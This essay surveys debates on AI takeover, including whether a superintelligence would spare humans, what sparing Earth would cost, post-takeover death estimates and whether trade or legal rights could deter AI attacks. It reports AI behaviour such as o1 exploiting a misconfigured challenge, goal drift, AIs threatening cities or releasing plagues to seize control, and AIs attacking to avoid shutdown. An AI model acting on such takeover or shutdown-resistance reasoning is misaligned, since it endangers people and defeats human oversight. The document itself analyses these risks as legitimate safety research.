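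They prove that a goal must contain a minimum amount of information about human preferences to be safe for a very capable AI to pursue. Most safe outcomes may prove impossible to achieve, so the AI would have to know about many of them. The minimum is roughly the number of safe outcomes it would have to know about, multiplied by the information needed to identify one. They suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes.

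The estimate depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose that pursuing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001 on a scale where 1 is best, that safety requires 0.5, and that the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to achieve any particular outcome. The formula gives a minimum of about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers already use far more data than that, but reaching the minimum would not make a goal safe. The proof also assumes that people's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about their opinion of any other. A second version allows it to reveal something about outcomes in the same group.

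Marklund and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean a result well below what people would have without AI, which need not involve anyone's death. They also prove that an AI whose goal contains only a little information about human preferences can do some good if it pursues that goal weakly enough. The danger therefore depends on both the goal and how hard the AI pursues it.

### Why limits might not last

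In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that an easygoing AI would keep people safe. One is that a lazy AI might build another AI that isn't lazy. An AI that wanted a million paperclips for as little work as possible could build a machine that makes as many as it can, since the machine would reach the target without further work from the AI.

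In the million-paperclip example, the penalty per unit prevents this only if it covers everything used on the AI's behalf. If it covers only the AI's own work, building a machine with no production limit might incur the lowest penalty. Even then, a machine that stopped at a million would meet the AI's goal just as well, so the argument shows only that a limit can fail this way.

Yudkowsky also argues that one open-ended part is enough to make a complicated goal dangerous. Suppose an AI wants a hundred things and can completely satisfy 99 of them. The hundredth is paperclips, each of which adds a billionth of a point to its score. Once it has satisfied the other 99, the AI can raise its score only by making paperclips, so it will act much like a paperclip maximizer.

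The outcome could be different if one of the 99 conflicted with making paperclips. Suppose the AI also values an intact mountain range at 10 points. It will convert the mountains if they would yield more than 10 billion paperclips, and a mountain range contains enough material for many more than that. The mountains would be safe if the total value of paperclips levelled off below 10 points.

He expects training will probably produce at least one open-ended part, because a goal that covers everything an AI knows about is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort. This is a conjecture about what training most easily produces, and he gives no experimental evidence for it. Many everyday tasks are already limited, so an AI could learn some limits from them.

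Finally, he argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would continue. People want AI to cure cancer, and he doubts that an AI that never tries hard could do it.

He gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI tested on a computer security challenge in 2024. It had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start because of a bug. o1 scanned the network, found another mistake in the setup, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that displayed the text. This shows that training can make an AI persistent and inventive. It doesn't show that o1 had an open-ended goal, since the task was complete once it found the text.

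Goals can also change while an AI is working. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (technical report, 2025), AI agents traded stocks with competing goals of making profits and reducing emissions. All of them drifted from their assigned goal, and they drifted further after spending longer on instrumental tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models generally resist this better, but can still drift after reading a record of themselves pursuing the opposite goal. An AI could therefore lose a limit on its goals over time, but it could also lose an open-ended goal.

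### Minds with many values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that a real intelligence could work like the paperclip maximizer. He argues that evolution has given animals many partly independent ways of telling good from bad, such as fear, pain and a dislike of bitter food, rather than a single score for judging everything. These ways of judging often conflict, so if an extreme plan satisfies one of them, the others will usually weigh against it.

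Heylighen thinks that this makes minds more adaptable, and that language models acquire something similar from training on the writing of many different people. He argues that such a model, asked to design a system that maximized paperclips, would never suggest making paperclips from human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

He also objects on mathematical grounds that no computer could find the plan that truly maximizes paperclips, or even list every obstacle to it, from termites to sunspots. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life offers far more possibilities than chess.

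But chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves either, and they still beat the best human players because they only need to find better moves than their opponents. Heylighen distinguishes well-defined problems like chess from problems about societies or the weather, where more computing power helps less because the information is incomplete. This gives some reason to doubt that an AI could defeat humanity, but no reason to think that an AI able to do so would choose not to.

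Having many values restrains an AI only if some of them give it a reason not to convert everything. An AI with separate desires for paperclips, staples and thumbtacks has several values but no reason to leave the Earth intact. Language models probably learn some concern for people, but whether a small concern would be enough depends on how much an AI would have to give up of its other goals to act on it.

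Grace makes a more modest case against treating an AI as a single optimizer. Nothing physical can maximize perfectly, because the calculation is too hard. Real systems are at best what she calls pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as going north when it is in the hallway. It would be useful, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent.

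This also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about developers. Companies may replace an AI that does too little, but Grace points out that they have reason to avoid one whose single-minded pursuit of its goal causes damage. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who try to help the company in unexpected ways. She expects the market to favour systems that achieve much of what users want without intolerable side effects. But she expects these systems to pursue goals harder than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people who are not customers.

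### How likely is a goal like the paperclip maximizer's?

An AI is most likely to convert everything if its goal and character have all the features in the table.

| Feature | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI always wants more | One open-ended part may be enough | Many tasks have a clear end |
| Using resources costs it nothing | It will not care about the cost unless its goal includes it | Developers pay for computing and have reason to discourage waste |
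| It cares about the future | Even a very impatient AI may wait for a large enough gain | Many tasks are finished within hours |
| It has no firm constraints | Current models break constraints, and an AI may trade penalties for gains | Developers can remove some options entirely |
| None of its other values stand in the way | Its other values may have nothing to do with people or the Earth | Language models learn from people who care about both |
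| It pursues its goal consistently | Training can reward persistence | Less consistent systems can be useful and are often easier to live with |

The first feature seems the easiest to produce by accident, because an instruction such as "increase profits" has no natural stopping point. The last two are harder to predict, because they depend on how training shapes an AI's whole set of values and habits. The paperclip maximizer has all six features by definition, but showing that a real AI had them would require separate evidence for each.

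An AI without some of these features might stop far short of converting everything and still kill everyone. If its goal were to cover only the Earth's land with solar panels, it would leave the oceans and the other planets alone, but people would have nowhere to grow food.

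## What would it cost a powerful AI to let humans live, and would it pay?

An AI that wanted to cover the Earth's land with solar panels could leave some fields bare so that people could grow food, and it would end up with only slightly fewer panels. Almost any use of the Earth or the Sun could leave room for humans if the AI gave up some of what it wanted. Once an AI has taken over, human survival may therefore depend on how much it would have to give up and whether it has any reason to do so.

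### Why a wholly indifferent AI would kill people

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would kill everyone if it were truly indifferent to humans and to every other creature that can feel. He argues that such an AI would use the Sun's energy and also burn the Earth's plants and animals for fuel, as long as burning them yielded more energy than it took. This is his reply to the common objection that the AI could mine asteroids and leave us alone, since space holds far more energy than the Earth does.

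An AI would gain little energy by burning living things. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of them gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. If he is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.0004 seconds. But even a tiny gain would make killing people worthwhile for an AI that loses nothing when they die.

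The AI could also kill people indirectly, for example by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, thinks it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate first.

Waste heat from an AI's industry could make the Earth's surface too hot for people. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Human civilization uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If an AI used a thousand times as much on Earth, from nuclear fusion for example, the planet would have to radiate about 17% more heat. Radiated heat increases with the fourth power of temperature, so by this rough calculation the Earth would warm by about 4% of its present 288 kelvins, or 11°C, even without any change in clouds, ice or greenhouse gases. At ten times that power, the warming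 would be about 80°C. If the AI's industry doubled every month, it would get from the first level to the second in a little over three months. To keep people alive on the surface, the AI would have to move its industry into space in time or slow its growth.

Soares also thinks an AI would have a reason to kill people for its own safety. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could threaten the first. He expects killing everyone would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this, especially if they tried to avoid being watched.

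Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, answered that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that running them would take little energy compared with what the person's own body uses. This rebuts the claim that the AI would need to kill people. But a wholly indifferent AI would have no reason to provide the guards, so Soares's conclusion about such an AI still seems right.

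### How much sunlight would the Earth need?

The cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight depends on how the AI builds its collectors. Light from the Sun spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches the Earth's distance, d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius, 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Its share of the light is therefore

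πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth.

A gap that let through only this much light would have to move with the Earth as it went around the Sun. The AI might find it simpler to leave a permanent gap, which would have to be a ring running all the way around the shell. At the Earth's distance, the ring would be 2πd long and 2R wide, so its share of the sphere would be

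(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R/d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 94,000 times as much as the moving gap, but still only one part in 23,000.

Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is about a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and sunlight reaches us from its whole face. If the collectors were as close to the Sun as Mercury is, a gap would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres to avoid dimming our sunlight. A permanent ring-shaped gap with that half-width would take up about 0.7% of the sphere. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth, so the AI could recover nearly all of that light, but only by building more collectors farther out.

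Keeping people alive somewhere else would take much less energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could run on about 800 billion watts. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Even if growing their food wasted 99% of the light, the share would be about two parts in 10¹³. People might survive this way in a sealed shelter, while the forests and oceans outside were destroyed.

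### What would a month's delay cost?

For an AI that planned to spread to other galaxies, one star's light would hardly matter. It might lose more by starting late, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this is happening. Under the standard model of cosmology, nothing that sets out from the Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, even at the speed of light. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about

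3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. He puts the loss at about three galaxies a year, out of about 20 billion. The proportion lost is nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% of the speed of light upwards.

The table uses Ord's rounded figures to estimate the cost of other delays.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
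|---|---|---|
| One day | About 1 in 2 trillion | 0.01 |
| One month | About 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| One year | About 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| Ten years | About 1 in 500 million | 30 |

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He adds that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast, as Soares and Yudkowsky do, should expect a delay of hours or days. He puts the total gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. By Ord's figures, an AI would lose a billionth of its resources in a delay of five years and a trillionth in a delay of two days. The estimate of the yearly loss rests on well-tested physics, but the length of the delay is a guess because it depends on industries that nobody has built.

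Leaving a gap in the collectors could cause some delay. If an AI needed a year of the Sun's full output to launch its spacecraft, losing 0.7% of the light would add less than three days.

Ord was asking whether humanity should hurry into space, and he concluded that it need not, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. The same reasoning could count against sparing humans. If leaving people alive permanently added more than a one-in-60-billion chance that the AI would lose everything, the AI would expect to lose more from that risk than from the month's delay. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could make the risk negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources. But at these odds, a small error in estimating how dangerous people are could matter more than all the sunlight and time lost by sparing them.

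### Would a tiny preference be enough?

Christiano argues that if killing everyone gains the AI so little, even a slight preference for people being alive or dead would decide whether it spared them. He complained that Soares had hardly discussed whether an AI would have any such preference. Soares answered that he had meant to explain only what an indifferent AI would do, and that showing AIs would be indifferent takes a further argument.

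Christiano points out that people spend small sums on all sorts of things. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, avoid killing strangers they hardly care about, or respect gods they don't believe in.

Yudkowsky compares asking a powerful AI to leave Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion, so $77 was the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share is of the Sun's light. He could easily afford to give away $77, but he won't give it to everyone who would like it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he would make fewer than three billion of them, far fewer than the number of things he could buy.

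Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. People would also be asking the AI to let them keep sunlight they already have, which seems a smaller request than asking a stranger for cash.

Yudkowsky had argued only that the size of a fortune doesn't by itself give its owner a reason to spend any of it on you. Arnault's donations don't refute this, because he makes them for reasons of his own. Another reader defended the comparison by asking why an AI should choose humans. It might have had a hundred generations of AI ancestors since the last one that humans built, each with as good a claim to a planet. If the AI cared about all of them equally, it would have to give up many times as much. But the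 comparison doesn't show that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all, and *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* leaves that for a separate argument.

Even an AI that cared somewhat about humans might not give up any resources to let them live. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research objects that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he would buy only peaches, rather than an apple once in every hundred purchases. Likewise, an AI that cared a little about the Earth and a lot about something else might use every galaxy for the other thing.

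Suppose an AI values each galaxy it reaches at one point, and sparing humanity would delay it by a month. It would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, so it would wait only if it valued human survival at more than 0.25 points. That is a tiny fraction of the 20 billion points within its reach. But a quarter of a galaxy still contains billions of stars, and an AI that cared only slightly about people might value human survival less than that.

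Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant caring enough to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would probably not spare anyone, but he thinks it is natural for a mind to treat some actions as bad in themselves. Even people who try to do the most good overall, he suggests, would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thinks this way of caring fits some common human behaviour, and minds in which many parts each influence decisions, but is a poor guide to typical AIs trained by reinforcement learning.

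### Would an AI be kind to the weak?

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might care is that humans often care a little about creatures with no power over them, as he pointed out in another exchange with Soares. People kill cows for meat, but they would rarely kill them for no benefit, and some try to find out what cows want. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to what weak creatures want, so AIs would have to be a million times less kind to devote less than a trillionth.

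Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, so they give us only one example of whether such minds are kind. Christiano thinks this example is still better evidence than a guess about which minds are likely to be kind. If an AI's preferences are a jumble of many parts, there are many chances for one of them to include some kindness, and acting on it would take so few resources that it would hardly put the AI at a disadvantage. AIs also learn from text written by people, who are often kind, and developers reward AIs for behaving kindly.

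As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky's answer is that human kindness came from a long series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and used their own feelings to work out what others felt. An AI would have a different history. Christiano replies that if so many different things can make a species kinder, kindness is probably not very rare, and another kind of mind might become kind for different reasons. He was more impressed by the argument that evolution stopped shaping humans when they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers will keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. That training might remove kindness, but only if being kind made AIs do worse in training.

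Soares's main objection is that many forms of kindness wouldn't keep us alive as we are. For example, an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would avoid wishing for something that ruined them. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are as kind as Christiano thinks. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would try to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

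Soares adds that an AI with a small concern can easily end up caring about something close to human survival rather than survival itself. An AI that liked having people around might like improved copies even more and use our atoms to make them, which Soares counts as killing us. Similarly, many people who wanted to preserve nature might change it a good deal, for example by preventing wild animals from suffering.

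Christiano thinks ordinary kindness includes paying attention to whether the recipients object. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. Nobody needs a complete theory of what humans would want on reflection to realise that they don't want to die. Soares said the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them into something it preferred.

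Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were arguing, raised a different problem, that an AI might begin with a recognisable concern for living people and lose it on reflection. It might conclude that kindness doesn't mean giving special weight to those who already exist, and that replacing them with other beings would be kinder. Habryka thinks he might reach a similar conclusion himself. Christiano doubts that humanity as a whole would, however long it reflected.

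Human history gives some support to both sides. People keep many horses they don't need for work because they like them. But the number of horses fell sharply after cars replaced them, and people have driven many other species extinct without wanting to. A general fondness for animals did little to protect a species that nobody in particular had to look out for. An AI might be better than people at noticing ways to prevent harm using few resources, but it would still have to want to.

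It therefore seems too confident to say that an AI would almost certainly have no concern for people, or to expect that any concern it had would take a form people would find acceptable. If developers failed to make an AI obey them, that would be some evidence that they had also failed to make it kind. It wouldn't be conclusive, because some people are kind to cows even though evolution didn't select for that.

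### When a small concern is not enough

All these calculations assume that an AI has already won and can wait without losing much. Christiano thinks that if people die after a takeover, the most likely cause is fighting among powerful AIs. AI society as a whole would lose very little from a few days' delay, but one of the competitors could lose a large share of everything.

Suppose two AIs at war have equal industries that double every month. If only one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it ends up half the size of its rival and may lose the war. By sparing people, it could then lose everything it wanted, instead of one part in 60 billion. Both might prefer to pause, but each would need to trust the other to do so. Soares doesn't expect long wars of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain an overwhelming advantage.

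A weak AI might also kill people to take control. It might threaten a city to make a government surrender, and carry out the threat if the government refused. Or it might start a pandemic because it had no other reliable way to stop people from fighting back. A much stronger AI could take control without killing many people, so takeovers by more capable AIs could be less deadly. Failed attempts could also kill many people, even if the AI that eventually succeeded did not. But Greenblatt notes that an AI might avoid killing people because it still needed human allies.

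Impatience could also increase how much an AI would lose by letting humans live. An AI that valued results 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose almost 1% of their value by waiting a month, hundreds of millions of times more than the loss from cosmic expansion. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make the AI less interested in a long campaign to take over.

An AI might care a little about people but never get around to helping them. People and organizations often neglect small things they would mildly like to do, because each one takes some attention to arrange. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial project might be better at following through than people are, but he doesn't rule out that it would fail to act.

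The AI might also have other plans for the Earth. Christiano suggests it could want this particular planet as a data centre, and the commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggests it might want to make the Earth more beautiful or more productive by some standard that excluded people. The argument that a tiny preference could save humanity therefore also implies that one could destroy it. Greenblatt replies that an AI could often satisfy both kinds of preference, since it could wreck the planet and still keep people alive elsewhere using very few of its resources.

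A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that keeping people alive could cost more as the AI's industry spreads. The AI spends nothing on air, water and food while the Earth provides them, but once it starts taking the planet apart, it has to make them itself, which is complicated. If it were willing to pay only a dollar for each person's survival, and a place in a space habitat cost more than that, it would let everyone die.

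### How many people might die after a takeover?

Several people have tried to combine these possibilities into a single estimate. Their estimates are personal judgements, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. They are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter most.

Greenblatt builds his guess of a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average, from three causes of death.

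The most important is industrial expansion. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. That includes AIs that care about people themselves and AIs that expect someone else to reward them for sparing people. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for reasons such as war or impatience. The chance that AIs have a small motive and that it is enough is therefore

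0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or about 70%, leaving a 30% chance that expansion kills most people. He lowers this to 25%, because some AIs might care about people a good deal and others might not want to expand quickly. In some of these cases a minority of people would survive, so he puts the chance of extinction from expansion at 15%.

He then adds smaller amounts for hostile AIs and for killing during the takeover.

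| Cause | Large-scale deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| Hostile motives | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5%, if expansion has not caused extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he guesses that about 35% of people die on average. The total is

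0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

The result depends heavily on the estimated 85% chance that AIs would have some motive to spare people. One reader of the Redwood Research notes shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions but puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. He gives only about 1% to the possibility that AIs would care about people because of their training, and most of the rest comes from possible deals with aliens. He argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about real people, they would probably have managed to prevent the takeover too. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with full power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, so if he accepted the reader's figure, he would have to conclude that extinction was much more likely than not.

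Other guesses fall between these. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Those figures imply a one-in-three chance of extinction, but the commenter later decided they were notably too high.

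Levin's reply to Greenblatt gives a much higher estimate. He expects about 89% of people to die, on average, if AIs take over. He expects people to fight rather than let industry boil the oceans, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but deaths can rise suddenly when these collapse.

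He compares this to airline accidents. Most kill nobody, and by his account roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. A crash would kill about half the passengers only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. Similarly, he thinks an AI would kill about half of humanity only if its abilities and aims fell within a narrow range. He also expects that some rogue AIs would behave irrationally and might kill people even when doing so greatly harmed their own interests.

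The comparison with accidents is loose because an AI, unlike a falling aircraft, can choose how many people to kill. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly to AIs that people have some hope of fighting. An AI with overwhelming power might disarm people without killing many of them.

His 89% also depends on what he counts as a takeover. Without assuming that one happens, he gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a few people alive in something like a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He doesn't show how he gets from these figures to 89%, but counting only the first two groups as takeovers gives almost exactly that result. If nearly everyone dies in the first group and half of people die in the second, the average is

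(0.29 + 0.04) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89

On this reconstruction, he leaves out any takeover in which fewer than 1% of people die. If such takeovers had a 10% chance, the average would fall to about 70%. Part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from different estimates of how likely an AI is to take power without killing many people.

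## Could trade or bargaining keep the peace?

People with incompatible goals usually live alongside one another. Two neighbours may each want the whole town to join their own church, yet they trade with each other and take a fence dispute to court. Neither has to care what the other wants. An AI that was indifferent to people might likewise leave them alive if it got more from dealing with them than from killing them.

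### Comparative advantage

A country has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than its trading partner would. Two countries can therefore both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 hotdog buns.

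| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so both gain by trading two buns for each hotdog.

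People might hope that a superintelligence would keep trading with humanity however capable it became. Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic behind this hope assumes both sides go on existing. It compares trading with humanity to ignoring humanity, and leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence takes humanity's land and uses it for its own production.

Horses could still do useful work after people had cars, but it was not always worth the hay they ate, and owners sent some to glue factories. A horse may always be worth hiring at some wage, but that wage can be too low to keep it alive. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans could not always get more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

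He also doubts that people could buy their sunlight from an AI. It would trade them sunlight for their work only if it valued what they made more than what it could make with the same sunlight. In the same way, Bernard Arnault would not pay $77 for an Oreo cookie, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can get one for less elsewhere.

### When does taking pay better than trading?

Yudkowsky's objection shows that trade need not protect the weaker party. Whether it does depends on what the stronger party would gain by taking over and what that would cost. In the hotdog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour each time the two countries restock. Suppose that owning Sylvania's land would save it S hours each time instead, after a single conquest that cost C hours of work. Over n rounds, conquest is better if

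n × (S − 1) > C

If S is 3 and C is 100, conquest breaks even after 50 rounds. If C is 1,000, it takes 500 rounds. A high C would therefore protect Sylvania from an impatient neighbour but not from one that planned far enough ahead. A serious chance of losing the war would protect Sylvania better, because Freedonia might then lose everything it could have made in later rounds.

Sylvania would be safest if its land were worth little. If S were 0.5, Freedonia would lose more in trade than it gained in land, so it would have no reason to attack even if conquest cost nothing. Trade could therefore protect people indefinitely if their work were worth more to an AI than everything they used up.

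In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that whether trade could keep the peace depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every job. If it is short of computer chips, using them to steer repair robots leaves less computing time for finding primes. People don't run on chips, so the AI might hire them to look after its servers and pay them in vaccine designs.

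If the AI is instead short of energy, people use up what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

A shortage of chips might not last, because an AI could use energy, metal and land to make more. It would then want resources that people need. People could also sell it land and metal they own, but Salib and Goldstein note that these sales would give the AI a reason to keep the peace only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, people would need to offer valuable work.

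### Why both sides can prefer a deal to a war

An AI might make a deal even with people whose work was worthless, because fighting them would use up things it wanted. The American political scientist James Fearon examined such deals between countries in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asking why rational leaders ever go to war when both sides would be better off agreeing to the same result without fighting.

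Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. The expected value of fighting is

0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

If each side expects to end up with $30 after a war, neither should accept less than that in a deal, but any split that gives both more is better for both than fighting. This range of deals exists because war is costly. Suppose one side has probability p of winning, and war would cost it a and its opponent b, both measured as shares of the total. Both sides then do better under any deal that gives the first side a share between p − a and p + b than they would by fighting.

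The table applies this to an AI and humanity, assuming that a war costs both of them the same.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Least the AI should accept | Most humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $30 | $70 |
| 90% | $20 | $70 | $30 |
| 99% | $1 | $98 | $2 |
| 100% | Nothing | $100 | Nothing |

A peaceful deal remains possible until the AI is certain to win a war and would lose nothing by fighting it, but people's share of the deal shrinks as the AI approaches that point. If people needed $5 to stay alive, a deal that left them only $2 would kill them without a war. Survival might take much less than this example suggests, since people need so little of the Sun's light. Even an AI that was certain to win should spare people if it would lose less by sparing them than by fighting them. But if it could release a plague, it might lose even less by killing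 everyone.

Assuming that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, Fearon finds three things that could stop rational opponents from reaching a deal: hidden information, an inability to make binding promises, and disputes over something nobody can divide.

Hidden information can make both sides too hopeful. If each is sure it will win the $100, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both of them that much. They could correct the mistake by comparing their strengths, but each has a reason to bluff or to keep its advantages secret. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. If Japan had told Russia how strong it was, Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining Japan's war plans might have ruined them.

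If an AI had found a way into a power grid and proved this to the grid's operators, they would close the gap. If it kept the access secret, people might underestimate it and offer it too little in a bargain, or it might overestimate itself and attack.

Some things are hard to divide, such as a throne that two princes want. Fearon doubts that this often explains wars, because the winner can usually compensate the loser, and rivals can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that these disputes are really problems of commitment, since a prince who lost the draw might raise an army anyway.

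Paperclips are easy to divide, so an AI that wanted them could settle for most of the Earth's steel. An AI whose only goal was for no humans to exist would gain nothing from a deal that left some alive. It could still agree to a gamble or a delay, but only if both sides could trust each other to honor the agreement.

That trust may be impossible if attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose war still costs each side $20, and the AI has an 80% chance of winning if it strikes first but only a 30% chance if humans do. The AI expects $60 from a surprise attack. Humans, with a 70% chance of winning if they strike first, expect $50 from theirs. No division of the $100 gives both sides as much as they expect from striking first, so at least one will always be tempted to break the peace.

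### Would rights for AIs make peace the better choice?

Salib and Goldstein think that present law would push humans and capable AIs towards war. An AI is its owner's property, and a company gains by shutting down or retraining an AI that doesn't fully share its goals. If the AI resisted, the government would take the company's side. The AI therefore has reason to attack first, and people who expect this have reason to attack even sooner. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" to mean any attempt to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down.

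They use made-up payoffs to show the problem.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

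Humans and AIs could sign a peace treaty, but no court would be left to enforce it if either side broke it and won. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough. People would give something up by granting that right, so AIs would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. The AI would gradually acquire what it needed instead of having to seize it all at once. It would also have property to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

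Suppose each deal gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001 points, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that an AI that expects to keep trading indefinitely would do better to respect people's rights than to destroy them. This holds only if trading has no known end date, because otherwise an AI could plan to attack when only a few deals remained.

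The proposal makes peace possible in Salib and Goldstein's model, but each side might still attack out of fear that the other will. If the AI attacks, humans still get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Peace is therefore the better choice only for a side that trusts the other to choose it too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help by giving everyone the same expectations about what the others will do.

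Their figures also depend on how much the AI cares about later deals. They leave impatience out of the model and suggest that including it would generally just mean more deals were necessary. But if the AI valued each deal 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them would be worth only

3 / 0.001 = 3,000 points

No number of deals would then match the 5,000 points from a surprise attack. More valuable or more frequent deals could solve this problem.

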